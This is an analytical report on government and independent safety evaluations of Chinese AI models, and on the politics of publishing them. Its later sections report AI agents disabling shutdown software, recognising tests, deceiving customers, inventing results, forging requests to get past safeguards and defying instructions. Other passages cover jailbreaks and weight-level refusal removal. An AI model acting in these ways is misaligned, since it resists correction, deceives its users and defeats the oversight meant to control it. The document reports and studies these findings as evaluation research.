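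In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 safety evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 and found stronger controls than in earlier V4 models (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*). The model could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. It disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests after a warning, and in 2 per cent when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. It also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. These were not CAISI's tests, so they cannot show how far the 2025 gap has closed, but they give buyers a reason not to judge DeepSeek's current models by the results for R1-0528.

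### How much of the criticism holds up

Hartford calls the 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes uncensored models and opposes developers' control over what users can do, so he has a stake in the argument. He is most clearly right that CAISI found no backdoor and no sign that downloaded DeepSeek models send data to China. NIST's summary does not claim that it found either. Semafor reported in July 2026 that nobody had produced solid evidence of hidden backdoors.

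He also wanted comparisons with Llama, Mistral and older American models. The older models could have shown whether DeepSeek was careless or merely at a stage that American developers had already passed. He overstates when he says that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open. His explanation for the jailbreaks, that DeepSeek spent less on safety training, may well be right, but it would not make the models any safer to use.

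Hartford also objects to the private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. CAISI needs some private tests because models may have trained on the public ones. But the hijacking test used a public framework, so other researchers can repeat much of it. Anyone can also download R1-0528 and gpt-oss, run both without filters and try the same jailbreaks on them.

The main defence of the report is that most of these objections do not undermine its largest findings. A difference between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to blame on chance, and Cisco had already found R1 unusually easy to jailbreak. CAISI called its results preliminary and said that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk. It added that it was not claiming that any model was better in general. Commerce Secretary Lutnick went well beyond this when he claimed that the report proved American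 dominance.

CAISI's later findings on V4 Pro's cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking were favourable to Chinese models, which also makes deliberate bias less likely. The defence is weaker for the 2025 censorship and cost findings, because CAISI tested for only one government's narratives and based the cost result on a single pair of models.

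## Whether measuring rivals differs in kind from safety testing

In one report, CAISI addressed whether GLM-5.2 will help an attacker, which matters to a company thinking of building on the model, and how far behind the model is, which matters to an official trying to win the AI race. It addressed both questions partly with the same test, using ExploitBench to measure how well the model hacks and to see whether its safeguards would make it refuse.

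The case for treating these as different kinds of work has four premises:

1. A safety tester asks whether a system could cause unacceptable harm, while someone measuring a rival asks who is ahead.
2. A safety tester can ask the developer to repair what the test finds. Against a rival's system, a government can only defend itself.
3. A mistaken safety test and a mistaken estimate of a rival have different costs.
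4. Evaluators get private versions of American models with the filters off, but only published weights or public services for Chinese ones.

If all four are right, a finding made for one purpose may mislead people who use it for the other.

### Objections to the premises

A judgement about harm concerns one system, and a ranking concerns at least two. If Anthropic releases a better model tomorrow, Kimi K3 falls further behind but is exactly as dangerous as it was today. The questions are clearly distinct, but each answer is hard to use without the other. If Chinese models stay a fixed number of months behind, they reach any level of ability that many months after American ones:

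date the follower crosses a threshold = date the leader crossed it + lag

AISI treats its lag estimate as "preparation time" for defenders who already have the best closed systems. Mythos Preview made its leap in hacking ability in April 2026. AISI's lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight model of similar ability between August and November, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict this, and one success could be luck. Still, the calculation needs both a safety finding about an American model and a measurement of Chinese ones.

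The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, rejected the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. NIST had put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Even a six-month lag was reassuring only while six-month-old American models could do little damage.

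Measuring a rival can also involve a threshold. Under MAIM, a government has to know whether a rival is close to an intelligence recursion, and the rival's rank matters less.

CAISI has no legal power to make Chinese developers repair their models, although it cannot compel American developers either. Chinese developers sometimes take precautions on their own. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Colville's newsletter issue *Closing in on Mythos 5* (November 2026) reports that Moonshot stripped dangerous cyber data from a newer model. Neither precaution seems to have achieved much. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and Moonshot's newer model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark.

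The ability to repair a model depends more on whether its weights are public than on its country of origin. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor customers, ban some of them, improve the filters or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, whether the model is American, like OpenAI's gpt-oss, or Chinese, like GLM-5.2. An American company can still add filters to its own copy of a Chinese model without the developer's permission.

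Mistakes do have different consequences in the two cases. If a safety test misses a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, nobody can take the model back. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Copies still circulate although the original is gone. A false alarm only delays a useful product, so a safety tester has reason to prefer overestimates. For someone deciding how much of a lead to give up for precautions, overestimating a rival's abilities can be as harmful as underestimating them.

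However, the difference is between the decisions, and the same measurement can inform both. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.3 and 45 per cent. A cautious defender should plan for the top of that range, while an official estimating the American lead should use the whole range. Both need the results of the same ten attempts and an accurate margin of error. In 1960, the Army's intelligence chief likewise kept his estimate separate from his precaution.

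The premise about access has become less accurate as Chinese developers have published better models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it could have retrained the model or removed its refusals. It had less control over the American models, which it reached only through online services, although some developers switched off the filters. It also had less control over Kimi K3, because CAISI and AISI published their findings four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The way K3 was hosted meant they could run only some of their cyber tests.

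Access to Chinese weights may not last. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, and exporters had to begin registering at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, American evaluators would have to use public services, and the premise about access would become much stronger.

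### The same instruments

The opposing view is that evaluators use the same tests for both jobs and that only the use of the results differs. CAISI's history supports this. NIST published CAISI's early experiments on agent hijacking as work on the security of AI agents in general, not aimed at any particular country's models, and later described the DeepSeek evaluation as part of the same effort. CAISI, AISI, Anthropic and Z.ai have all reported results from ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed.

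The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is a good test of this view because its results support two quite different conclusions. In the simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to one part of a company network and has to steal passwords, move between machines, reverse-engineer software, tamper with the system that builds the company's programs, and take data out. The evaluators estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. They gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

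NIST reports these results, with the American ExploitBench score taken from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best American models | K3 as a share of the American result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% | 42% |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 | 14–17% |
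| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0% |

K3 is behind on every measure, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The average number of steps understates the gap because later steps are harder. TechInformed explains that they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The average also includes the one attempt that reached step 32. The other nine must have averaged about 15, so K3 usually stalled before halfway.

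For the owner of a badly defended network, the complete attack matters more than the average. If K3 succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance of at least one success is 65 per cent in ten attempts and 90 per cent in 22. The evaluators did not publish a price for K3, but AISI estimated that a similar run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. An American model that succeeds seven times in ten has a 91 per cent chance with two attempts. The American lead is very large on a single attempt, but it matters much less to the victim when attempts are cheap.

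"The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built a route through it. A real company might notice the first failed attack and stop the rest. CAISI and AISI therefore concluded only that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had given it access. That is still worrying, because anyone can now download K3.

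The same ten attempts can support both "behind" and "dangerous", but the purpose of the evaluation affects which conclusion readers notice. NIST's key findings begin with K3 performing "significantly below" the best models, and the complete attack appears only in the detailed results. A safety tester writing for small businesses would presumably have put the attack first.

The assessment also suggests that an American safety measure may have slowed a rival. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking. This would explain why K3 did better on general tests than on cyber tests. But the accusation is unproven, and the newer Moonshot model shows that any such handicap did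 not last.

### Equal conditions or maximum effort

The claim that only the use differs has a weakness, because evaluators have to choose settings before they run a test, and no single setting is ideal for both comparing models and estimating a threat. A fair comparison needs equal conditions for all the models, while a threat estimate needs evaluators to draw out a model's full ability (called *elicitation*), with as much time, money and expertise as the rival might have.

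CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains choices of both kinds, as well as some that reflect how people ordinarily use the models:

| Choice | What CAISI did | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in capability tests | Off for the American models, none added to GLM-5.2 | Both purposes |
| Token budget for each task | The same for every model | Fair comparison |
| Software that lets the model act as an agent | A standard program for every model | Fair comparison |
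| Refusals trained into the models | Left in place for every model | Fair comparison |
| Settings for GLM-5.2 | As Z.ai recommends, with maximum thinking | Maximum ability |
| Version of GLM-5.2 | The compressed one that Z.ai itself seems to offer | Ordinary use |
| Filters in security and safeguard tests | On for the American models, none added to GLM-5.2 | Ordinary use |

The choices are mostly reasonable. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's results to check that it had set up the compressed version properly. But tests that combine these choices do not measure the most that the Chinese government, or a well-funded criminal group, could do with GLM-5.2. AISI's tests have the same limit, and Lyptus's experiment with larger token budgets showed how much it can matter.

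Set-up affects scores in smaller ways too. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24 per cent in the later Kimi K3 assessment, a difference larger than the margin of error CAISI gave for the first score.

"Equal conditions" is also ambiguous. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The money for one Opus run would therefore buy about 71 runs with V4 Pro. Those extra attempts would help an attacker a great deal if V4 Pro sometimes succeeded, but hardly at all if it always got stuck at the same step.

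Comparing one model's tuned score with another's untuned score misstates the gap between them. Suppose a month of tuning would raise the ExploitBench score of Moonshot's K3 from 32 to 45 per cent and the best American score from 76 to 85. An official measuring the gap can compare 32 with 76 or 45 with 85, but comparing 45 with 76 would make the American lead look smaller than it is. To judge what K3 could do, the official should use 45.

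An evaluator can handle the need for different settings by testing each model twice, once under standard conditions and once with as much effort as possible. That costs more, and CAISI has a small budget. This need is still the best argument for keeping the two activities apart, but it requires separate results, not necessarily separate organisations or tests.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's refusals only by changing the prompt. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model or use "abliteration", which alters the weights to remove most refusals. These methods might work better than prompting, so the results show only the minimum extent to which the model can be misused, and CAISI itself calls the results "a lower bound".

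Later tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that the true figure may be much higher. According to Kumari, Anthropic's researchers made an abliterated version that refused less and could still do most normal tasks. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. AISI didn't need to alter DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the model refused some cyber tasks, mostly reverse engineering, AISI repeated the request a few times.

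The bound concerns a model's willingness to help, and removing its refusals does not make it a better hacker. For an open-weight model, the capability score is therefore a better guide to what determined criminals can do, and the safeguard results to what casual users can do. The safeguards of closed American models matter more because customers cannot remove the filters. A new jailbreak could defeat these safeguards too, but the developer could then respond.

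### Tests of deception, sabotage and loss of control

Safety testing also covers harm that a system causes through its own behaviour. An AI agent might deceive its user, sabotage work or resist shutdown, and a sufficiently capable one might escape human control. Does any of CAISI's work on Chinese models test for such behaviour?

Its published assessments cover subjects from hacking to censorship, but not deception, sabotage or loss of control. Agent hijacking comes closest because a hijacked agent acts against its user, but it does so on an attacker's instructions.

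Anzen Research, a little-known group that published its own audit of Kimi K3, made a similar criticism. It wrote that the official assessment examined what K3 could do but did not include an "intent-side audit". In the group's own tests, K3 nearly always recognised that it was being evaluated, and its rate of misaligned behaviour changed several-fold between two configurations. The group has published its logs, so others can check these findings. The findings also show why a government might hesitate to rank models by their conduct, since a ranking that changes with the configuration would give officials little information about either country's models.

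The omission of deception tests may have nothing to do with rivalry. In describing CAISI's national-security work, NIST emphasises cyber, biological and chemical risks from all AI, including American models. Tests of deception are also less mature than tests of hacking. But lack of access does not explain the omission, because CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights.

Evaluators could learn something about a model's conduct from the tests they already run. They could declare one of the 20 or so computers in "The Last Ones" off limits and record whether the model attacked it anyway. If evaluators score only the answer, a model that breaks the rules and gets the right answer scores well. Irregular, the security company that tested GLM-5.3, recommends measuring obedience as well as success, according to Qazinform.

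Chinese researchers and independent groups have done more on this than government evaluators have published. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, tested whether DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people when acting as an agent. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory after the testers had told it not to interfere. The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access. The group therefore used the public service and could not study the model as deeply as CAISI could have with the weights.

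Reuters journalists reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Most were controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures. The journalists found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*.

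In one of these experiments, agents competing for a fictional customer's contract made false claims in 88 per cent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88 per cent with Moonshot's Kimi-K2. The rates rose by 12 to 20 percentage points when the agents could learn from earlier rounds. American models behaved similarly, according to The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, so the experiment is evidence of a problem with AI agents generally, not just Chinese ones. In another study, 11 Chinese and American agents faced broken tools and missing files, and some invented results instead of reporting that they had failed.

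DeepSeek also said in September 2026 that some of its agents had tried during training to forge user requests and bypass safeguards to obtain answers. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviewed Chinese developers' technical papers and found agents exploiting network access they already had, and sometimes crashing internal systems. None of the papers disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment, but that is weak reassurance because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Colville notes that American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either.

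The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to count how often Chinese developers publish safety results at all. Its report of October 2026 covers 857 models that nine large companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, which carried the Reuters report, SemiAnalysis found:

| | Releases | Share of all releases |
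|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that particular model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 95% |

A result counted only if it was a figure or a substantive finding about something like harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the developer had tested the model did not count. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the sample included 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

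This way of counting lowers the percentage. If a developer releases one model in ten sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, SemiAnalysis counts one release out of ten. The firm warns against ranking companies by these figures because each company names and divides its versions differently. It also says that the lack of a published result does not prove that nobody ran a test. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, so readers cannot conclude from the 3.6 per cent that Chinese developers disclose less. Some American companies do, however, publish safety reports for major models.

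The same report also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This narrower finding is more useful because it doesn't depend on how many sizes a model comes in. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2026 lists deceiving evaluators and concealing capabilities as AI risks, but SemiAnalysis notes that it places no mandatory duties on developers based on their models' capabilities.

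China also had no obvious state body to fill the gap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American institutes. In June 2025 the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. If American and British evaluators measure only hacking and Chinese developers publish little, officials in both countries have to judge how controllable Chinese AI is from a few academic studies and small audits.

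### Three hard cases

Suppose an American hospital uses a Chinese open-weight model to summarise patients' records. The hospital's questions are still mostly those of ordinary safety testing, such as whether the model leaves out allergies or whether a malicious email can make it reveal records. The hospital cares how the model compares with the alternatives it could afford, but hardly cares whether the model is four or eight months behind the frontier. The hospital can also fix many faults by adding filters, retraining its copy or requiring a doctor to check every summary.

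The model's Chinese origin adds the risk of a backdoor, which the hospital probably could not rule out by testing. The hospital may also not know that the model is Chinese, because a supplier can adapt and rename it without saying where it came from. An evaluator would therefore need to test the finished product in the hospital's own set-up. GLM-5.2's results on CAISI's servers, good or bad, would not settle whether a customised version was safe for patients.

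In another case, Chinese spies steal the weights of an American model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release. American evaluators have already tested the model, and the theft doesn't change its abilities, but it makes some of their results much more relevant than others. Anthropic reported that the simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against its safeguarded Claude models. Those safeguards would offer little protection against thieves who could run the weights without Anthropic's filters.

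If someone stole Mythos Preview, the useful results would be those CAISI obtained with the filters off, which it collected partly to compare American models with Chinese ones. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench that way, against 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. The 57 per cent would become a minimum estimate of what the thieves could do, since they could also remove the model's trained-in refusals and spend more on each task. A safety test of an American system would then serve as a threat assessment of a rival without anyone rerunning it. The evaluators would still need intelligence agencies to tell them about the theft.

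The last case is a rival model that is weaker than the best American one but harder to control. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on the behaviour in the Reuters review. He said that American laboratories were seeing the same warning signs and that the Chinese examples came from "less capable systems". He did not think they were particularly dangerous yet, but expected agents to misbehave more competently as they improved. The review does not establish that Chinese models are harder to control than American ones.

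To see what a ranking would miss, suppose that harm requires an agent both to attempt an unauthorised attack and to succeed. The success rates here are those of Kimi K3 and the best American model on "The Last Ones", and the rates of attempting an attack are invented:

| | Attempts an unauthorised attack | Succeeds if it tries | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, more controllable model | 1% of tasks | 70% | 0.7% of tasks |
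| Weaker, less controllable model | 20% of tasks | 10% | 2% of tasks |

The weaker model causes nearly three times as much harm per task. Capability still matters, because the weaker model would cause less harm than the stronger one if it succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. In both versions, an evaluator who measured only capability would rank the weaker model as the smaller problem, while one who measured only conduct would rank it as the larger. Better hacking skills could make this model more dangerous even if its developer never caught up with the Americans, and a government watching only the capability gap would see no change.

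## Publication, secrecy and independence of the findings

In 2026 American officials disagreed about who should see CAISI's findings. In June the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI still published more assessments of Chinese models, but its results on American models have mostly stayed inside the government.

### The record for 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
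| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June | Officials reportedly tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
| August | Congress starts asking why publication has stopped |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes an assessment of GLM-5.3, according to Anthropic's researchers |
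| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing |

The account of the June request comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, asked for a halt while the government carried out a new executive order. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model testing to focus more on security. Other officials resented Cairncross's influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued to test models for other agencies.

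The July assessments are inconsistent with a complete halt. Officials may have lifted it after a few weeks or exempted Chinese models, but neither explanation has been confirmed. In November, the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but Anthropic's researchers and two news outlets describe a September assessment of GLM-5.3. That assessment was easy to miss because the centre's website still featured GLM-5.2 as news in late November. The Associated Press may also have been referring mainly to American systems.

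Congress seems to have learned little. On 16 October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She gave him until 6 November to respond (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). She did not mention CAISI when she announced the letter, so the August questions may have come from other members.

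CAISI treated American and Chinese models differently even before the halt. As of June 2026, NIST's list of the centre's publications included two pre-release model tests conducted jointly with Britain, both from when the centre was the AI Safety Institute. The later model evaluations on the list appear to be of Chinese models, with American ones used only for comparison. UK AISI, by contrast, had published only on American systems until 2026, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August article in Just Security by Daniel Remler, a former State Department official now at CNAS. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their newest models listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI.

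In July CAISI named the American models it compared with GLM-5.2. A week later it compared Kimi K3 with an average for the best American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) noted that CAISI did not name these models. Without their names and release dates, readers cannot work out how many months K3 is behind.

There is a reasonable case for publishing more about Chinese models, because American companies already publish safety reports on their main models and Chinese companies rarely do. But a buyer can't tell from CAISI's work whether the newest American model would fail the same test.

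### What publication gains and gives away

Companies choosing a model need results on security and cost before they build on it, and they have few independent sources. Remler writes that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly. According to Remler, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with the results. The findings came out on 30 September, after DeepSeek had released two newer models. Publishing them sooner would have revealed very little, because an attacker cannot work out from a hijacking rate what to write in a malicious email.

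Defenders need prompt warning of what attackers can now do. According to NIST's dates, CAISI spent up to 22 days assessing GLM-5.2 and another nine publishing the results, so defenders got the findings 31 days after the model became available to download. They got the K3 findings four days before the planned release of its weights. Criminals can also learn from such reports which free model is best at hacking, but a competent criminal could find that out by trying the models, so publication probably helps defenders more. The exact malicious requests that a model answered would be more useful to criminals, and CAISI keeps those private.

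Officials can ignore a secret assessment without anyone outside noticing. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted the model, with little apparent influence on the decision. Officials may not welcome publication, because it makes them explain why they acted against a finding or failed to act on it.

Remler argues that publication also helps officials persuade others, because a ban on Chinese models without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. One of his examples weakens the argument. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned antivirus products from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. The ban did not depend on how well the software worked. Officials could try the same reasoning against Moonshot without testing K3.

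Moonshot learns little about K3 from a published score, since it can run ExploitBench itself. It learns more about American systems. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives Mythos Preview's scores on nine tests with the system-level safeguards off, which no Chinese laboratory could properly have measured. The K3 report reveals less about American systems because it averages the scores of unnamed models. Publishing weaknesses also helps Chinese developers fix their products, which is good for an American hospital that uses one, but an official trying to preserve a lead may count it as a loss. Judging by the race models discussed earlier, the effect of a published gap on the race depends partly on how close the rivals are.

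Chinese readers follow such work. On 2 September 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu published a partial translation of a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI. The headline presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing on two fronts, and the editors warned that it did not represent objective facts. An American warning about Chinese AI can promote that AI in China. But this is one article about a think tank's work, and it does not show what Chinese officials or laboratories learn from CAISI.

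The Pentagon has made a broader case for secrecy. In 2026 its weapons-testing office removed its public reports, and an official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. Critics replied that secrecy would reduce oversight of an office whose staff the Pentagon had already cut by about 74 per cent, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon's argument is stronger for American weapons than for GLM-5.2, which China can examine for itself. It could justify withholding some results on American models, but it hardly justifies withholding GLM-5.2's scores.

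### Pressure to report a lead or a threat

The government has an interest in the results of comparisons between American and Chinese models because they can show that it is winning. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also promotes American AI, so it would presumably like to report a large lead. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he said that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

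A security agency has reason to prefer findings that show a small lead and a dangerous rival, because they support its requests for money, authority and restrictions. It may also prefer to publish nothing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter requiring secrecy. Officials in charge of export controls could present a growing lag in Chinese models as proof that the controls work, and a shrinking one as a reason to tighten them.

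Publishing only some accurate results can mislead the public. Suppose CAISI correctly measures five Chinese models and finds lags of three, five, six, eight and nine months, an average of 6.2. If the Commerce Department publishes only lags of six months or more, the public sees an average of 7.7. If a security agency publishes only lags of six months or less, the public sees 4.7. Some critics raised the possibility of altered figures with the Associated Press but offered no example. Delay and selective publication are the more realistic worry, given what happened to the R1 results and the reported halt.

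These pressures would offset each other only if readers could see both sides. In the missile-gap estimates, the armed services printed their dissents beside the majority's figures. CAISI publishes a single result, and officials above the center can decide whether to release it.

CAISI's leaders are in a weak position to resist political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. Some people welcome closer ties to the White House because CAISI could gain prominence and money, the Associated Press notes. Closer ties could also make it harder to publish a finding that the president dislikes. Lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War (formerly Defense), according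 to Transformer. That would reduce the commercial pressure on CAISI, but probably increase the pressure to find a threat.

### Possible checks

CAISI could prove that it had not picked its tests to suit the results by publishing the tests, their weights and the rule for choosing American models before running them. Officials could then not drop a test because the Chinese model did well on it. They could still pick a suite they expected to favour American models, or withhold the whole report. A suite that never changed would also go out of date, as the mathematics tests already have.

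UK AISI has no mandate to promote American models, and Remler thinks joint US-UK findings are harder for China to dismiss as protectionism. A partner with the same results can also object if the Americans misreport them. But the two governments are allies with similar security worries, so Britain is a better check on exaggeration of the American lead than of the Chinese threat. A joint report is also only one measurement, so separate tests, such as AISI's own estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, give better confirmation.

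**Outside replication.** Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat much of CAISI's work. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks are public, and CAISI reports the version and many of the settings it used. Outsiders can check far less of its work on security and safeguards, because the hijacking test and the sets of malicious questions are private.

The American scores are harder to check because the public cannot get the unfiltered versions that CAISI tested. Inflating them would therefore be the safest way for a government to exaggerate its lead. UK AISI, which also tests American models, is much better placed than a university to catch this.

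**Classified annexes.** CAISI could publish its findings on a Chinese model and put the most sensitive details in a classified annex, such as successful attack prompts and the abilities of unreleased American systems. But officials might move everything inconvenient into the annex. Someone outside the executive branch would have to read both parts and confirm that the public one was a fair summary. Congressional committees could do this, but Lofgren's unanswered letters suggest that they would need a legal right to the documents.

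### The proposal for a report within 72 hours

On 12 June 2026, in the same week as the news of the halt, CNAS published *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), which called for much faster publication. It proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Classified or confidential parts would go to the rest of the government, and to allies where appropriate, within 96 hours.

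The rule would cover new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The department would announce in advance which developers and systems it would test. Its standard tests, designed with the departments of Defense, Energy and State, would cover at least hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. The Energy Department's national laboratories would run separate classified tests, for instance on biological weapons design, and write summaries that the government could release.

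Remler complained that CAISI published its first three assessments weeks or months after finishing the analysis. The complaint fits R1 better than V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* confirms that CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on it by 1 May.

Three days would still be faster than any assessment CAISI has completed. The K3 assessment took a week and covered only hacking. In 72 hours, a team could run automated benchmarks and known jailbreaks, but would have little time to develop new attacks or correct a faulty set-up. Rushing also makes mistakes more likely, such as leaving out a developer's recommended prompt. These mistakes would usually make the Chinese model look weaker than it is. That would suit a department that wants a lead, but it would mislead defenders. CAISI would need to label the first results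 as a minimum and update them later.

The work would also be expensive. If seven developers each made four major releases a year, CAISI would have to publish 28 assessments, compared with the six it produced in its first year of testing Chinese models. Remler asked for $10–20 million a year for this work, or about $360,000 to $710,000 per assessment. In August he estimated that a robust CAISI, whose duties would include regular evaluations of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year.

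The deadline may matter more for independence than for speed. If everyone knows that a report is due on Thursday, officials can't quietly hold it until the result suits them. A two-week deadline would provide most of this protection and allow better tests, and defenders could receive a short preliminary warning when a model seems dangerous.

Remler also wants assessments to focus on what Chinese models can do rather than how far behind they are. He argues that rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. Focusing on capabilities would reduce the temptation to advertise a lead, although his assessments would still compare each model with its American and Chinese peers. It would not reduce the temptation to exaggerate a threat.

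His 72-hour rule applies only to Chinese models, so what the public learns about each country's AI would still differ. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, including American ones, for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and suggests making market access depend on the results. If CAISI published those results on the same schedule for both countries, readers could see when an American model failed a test that a Chinese one had passed.
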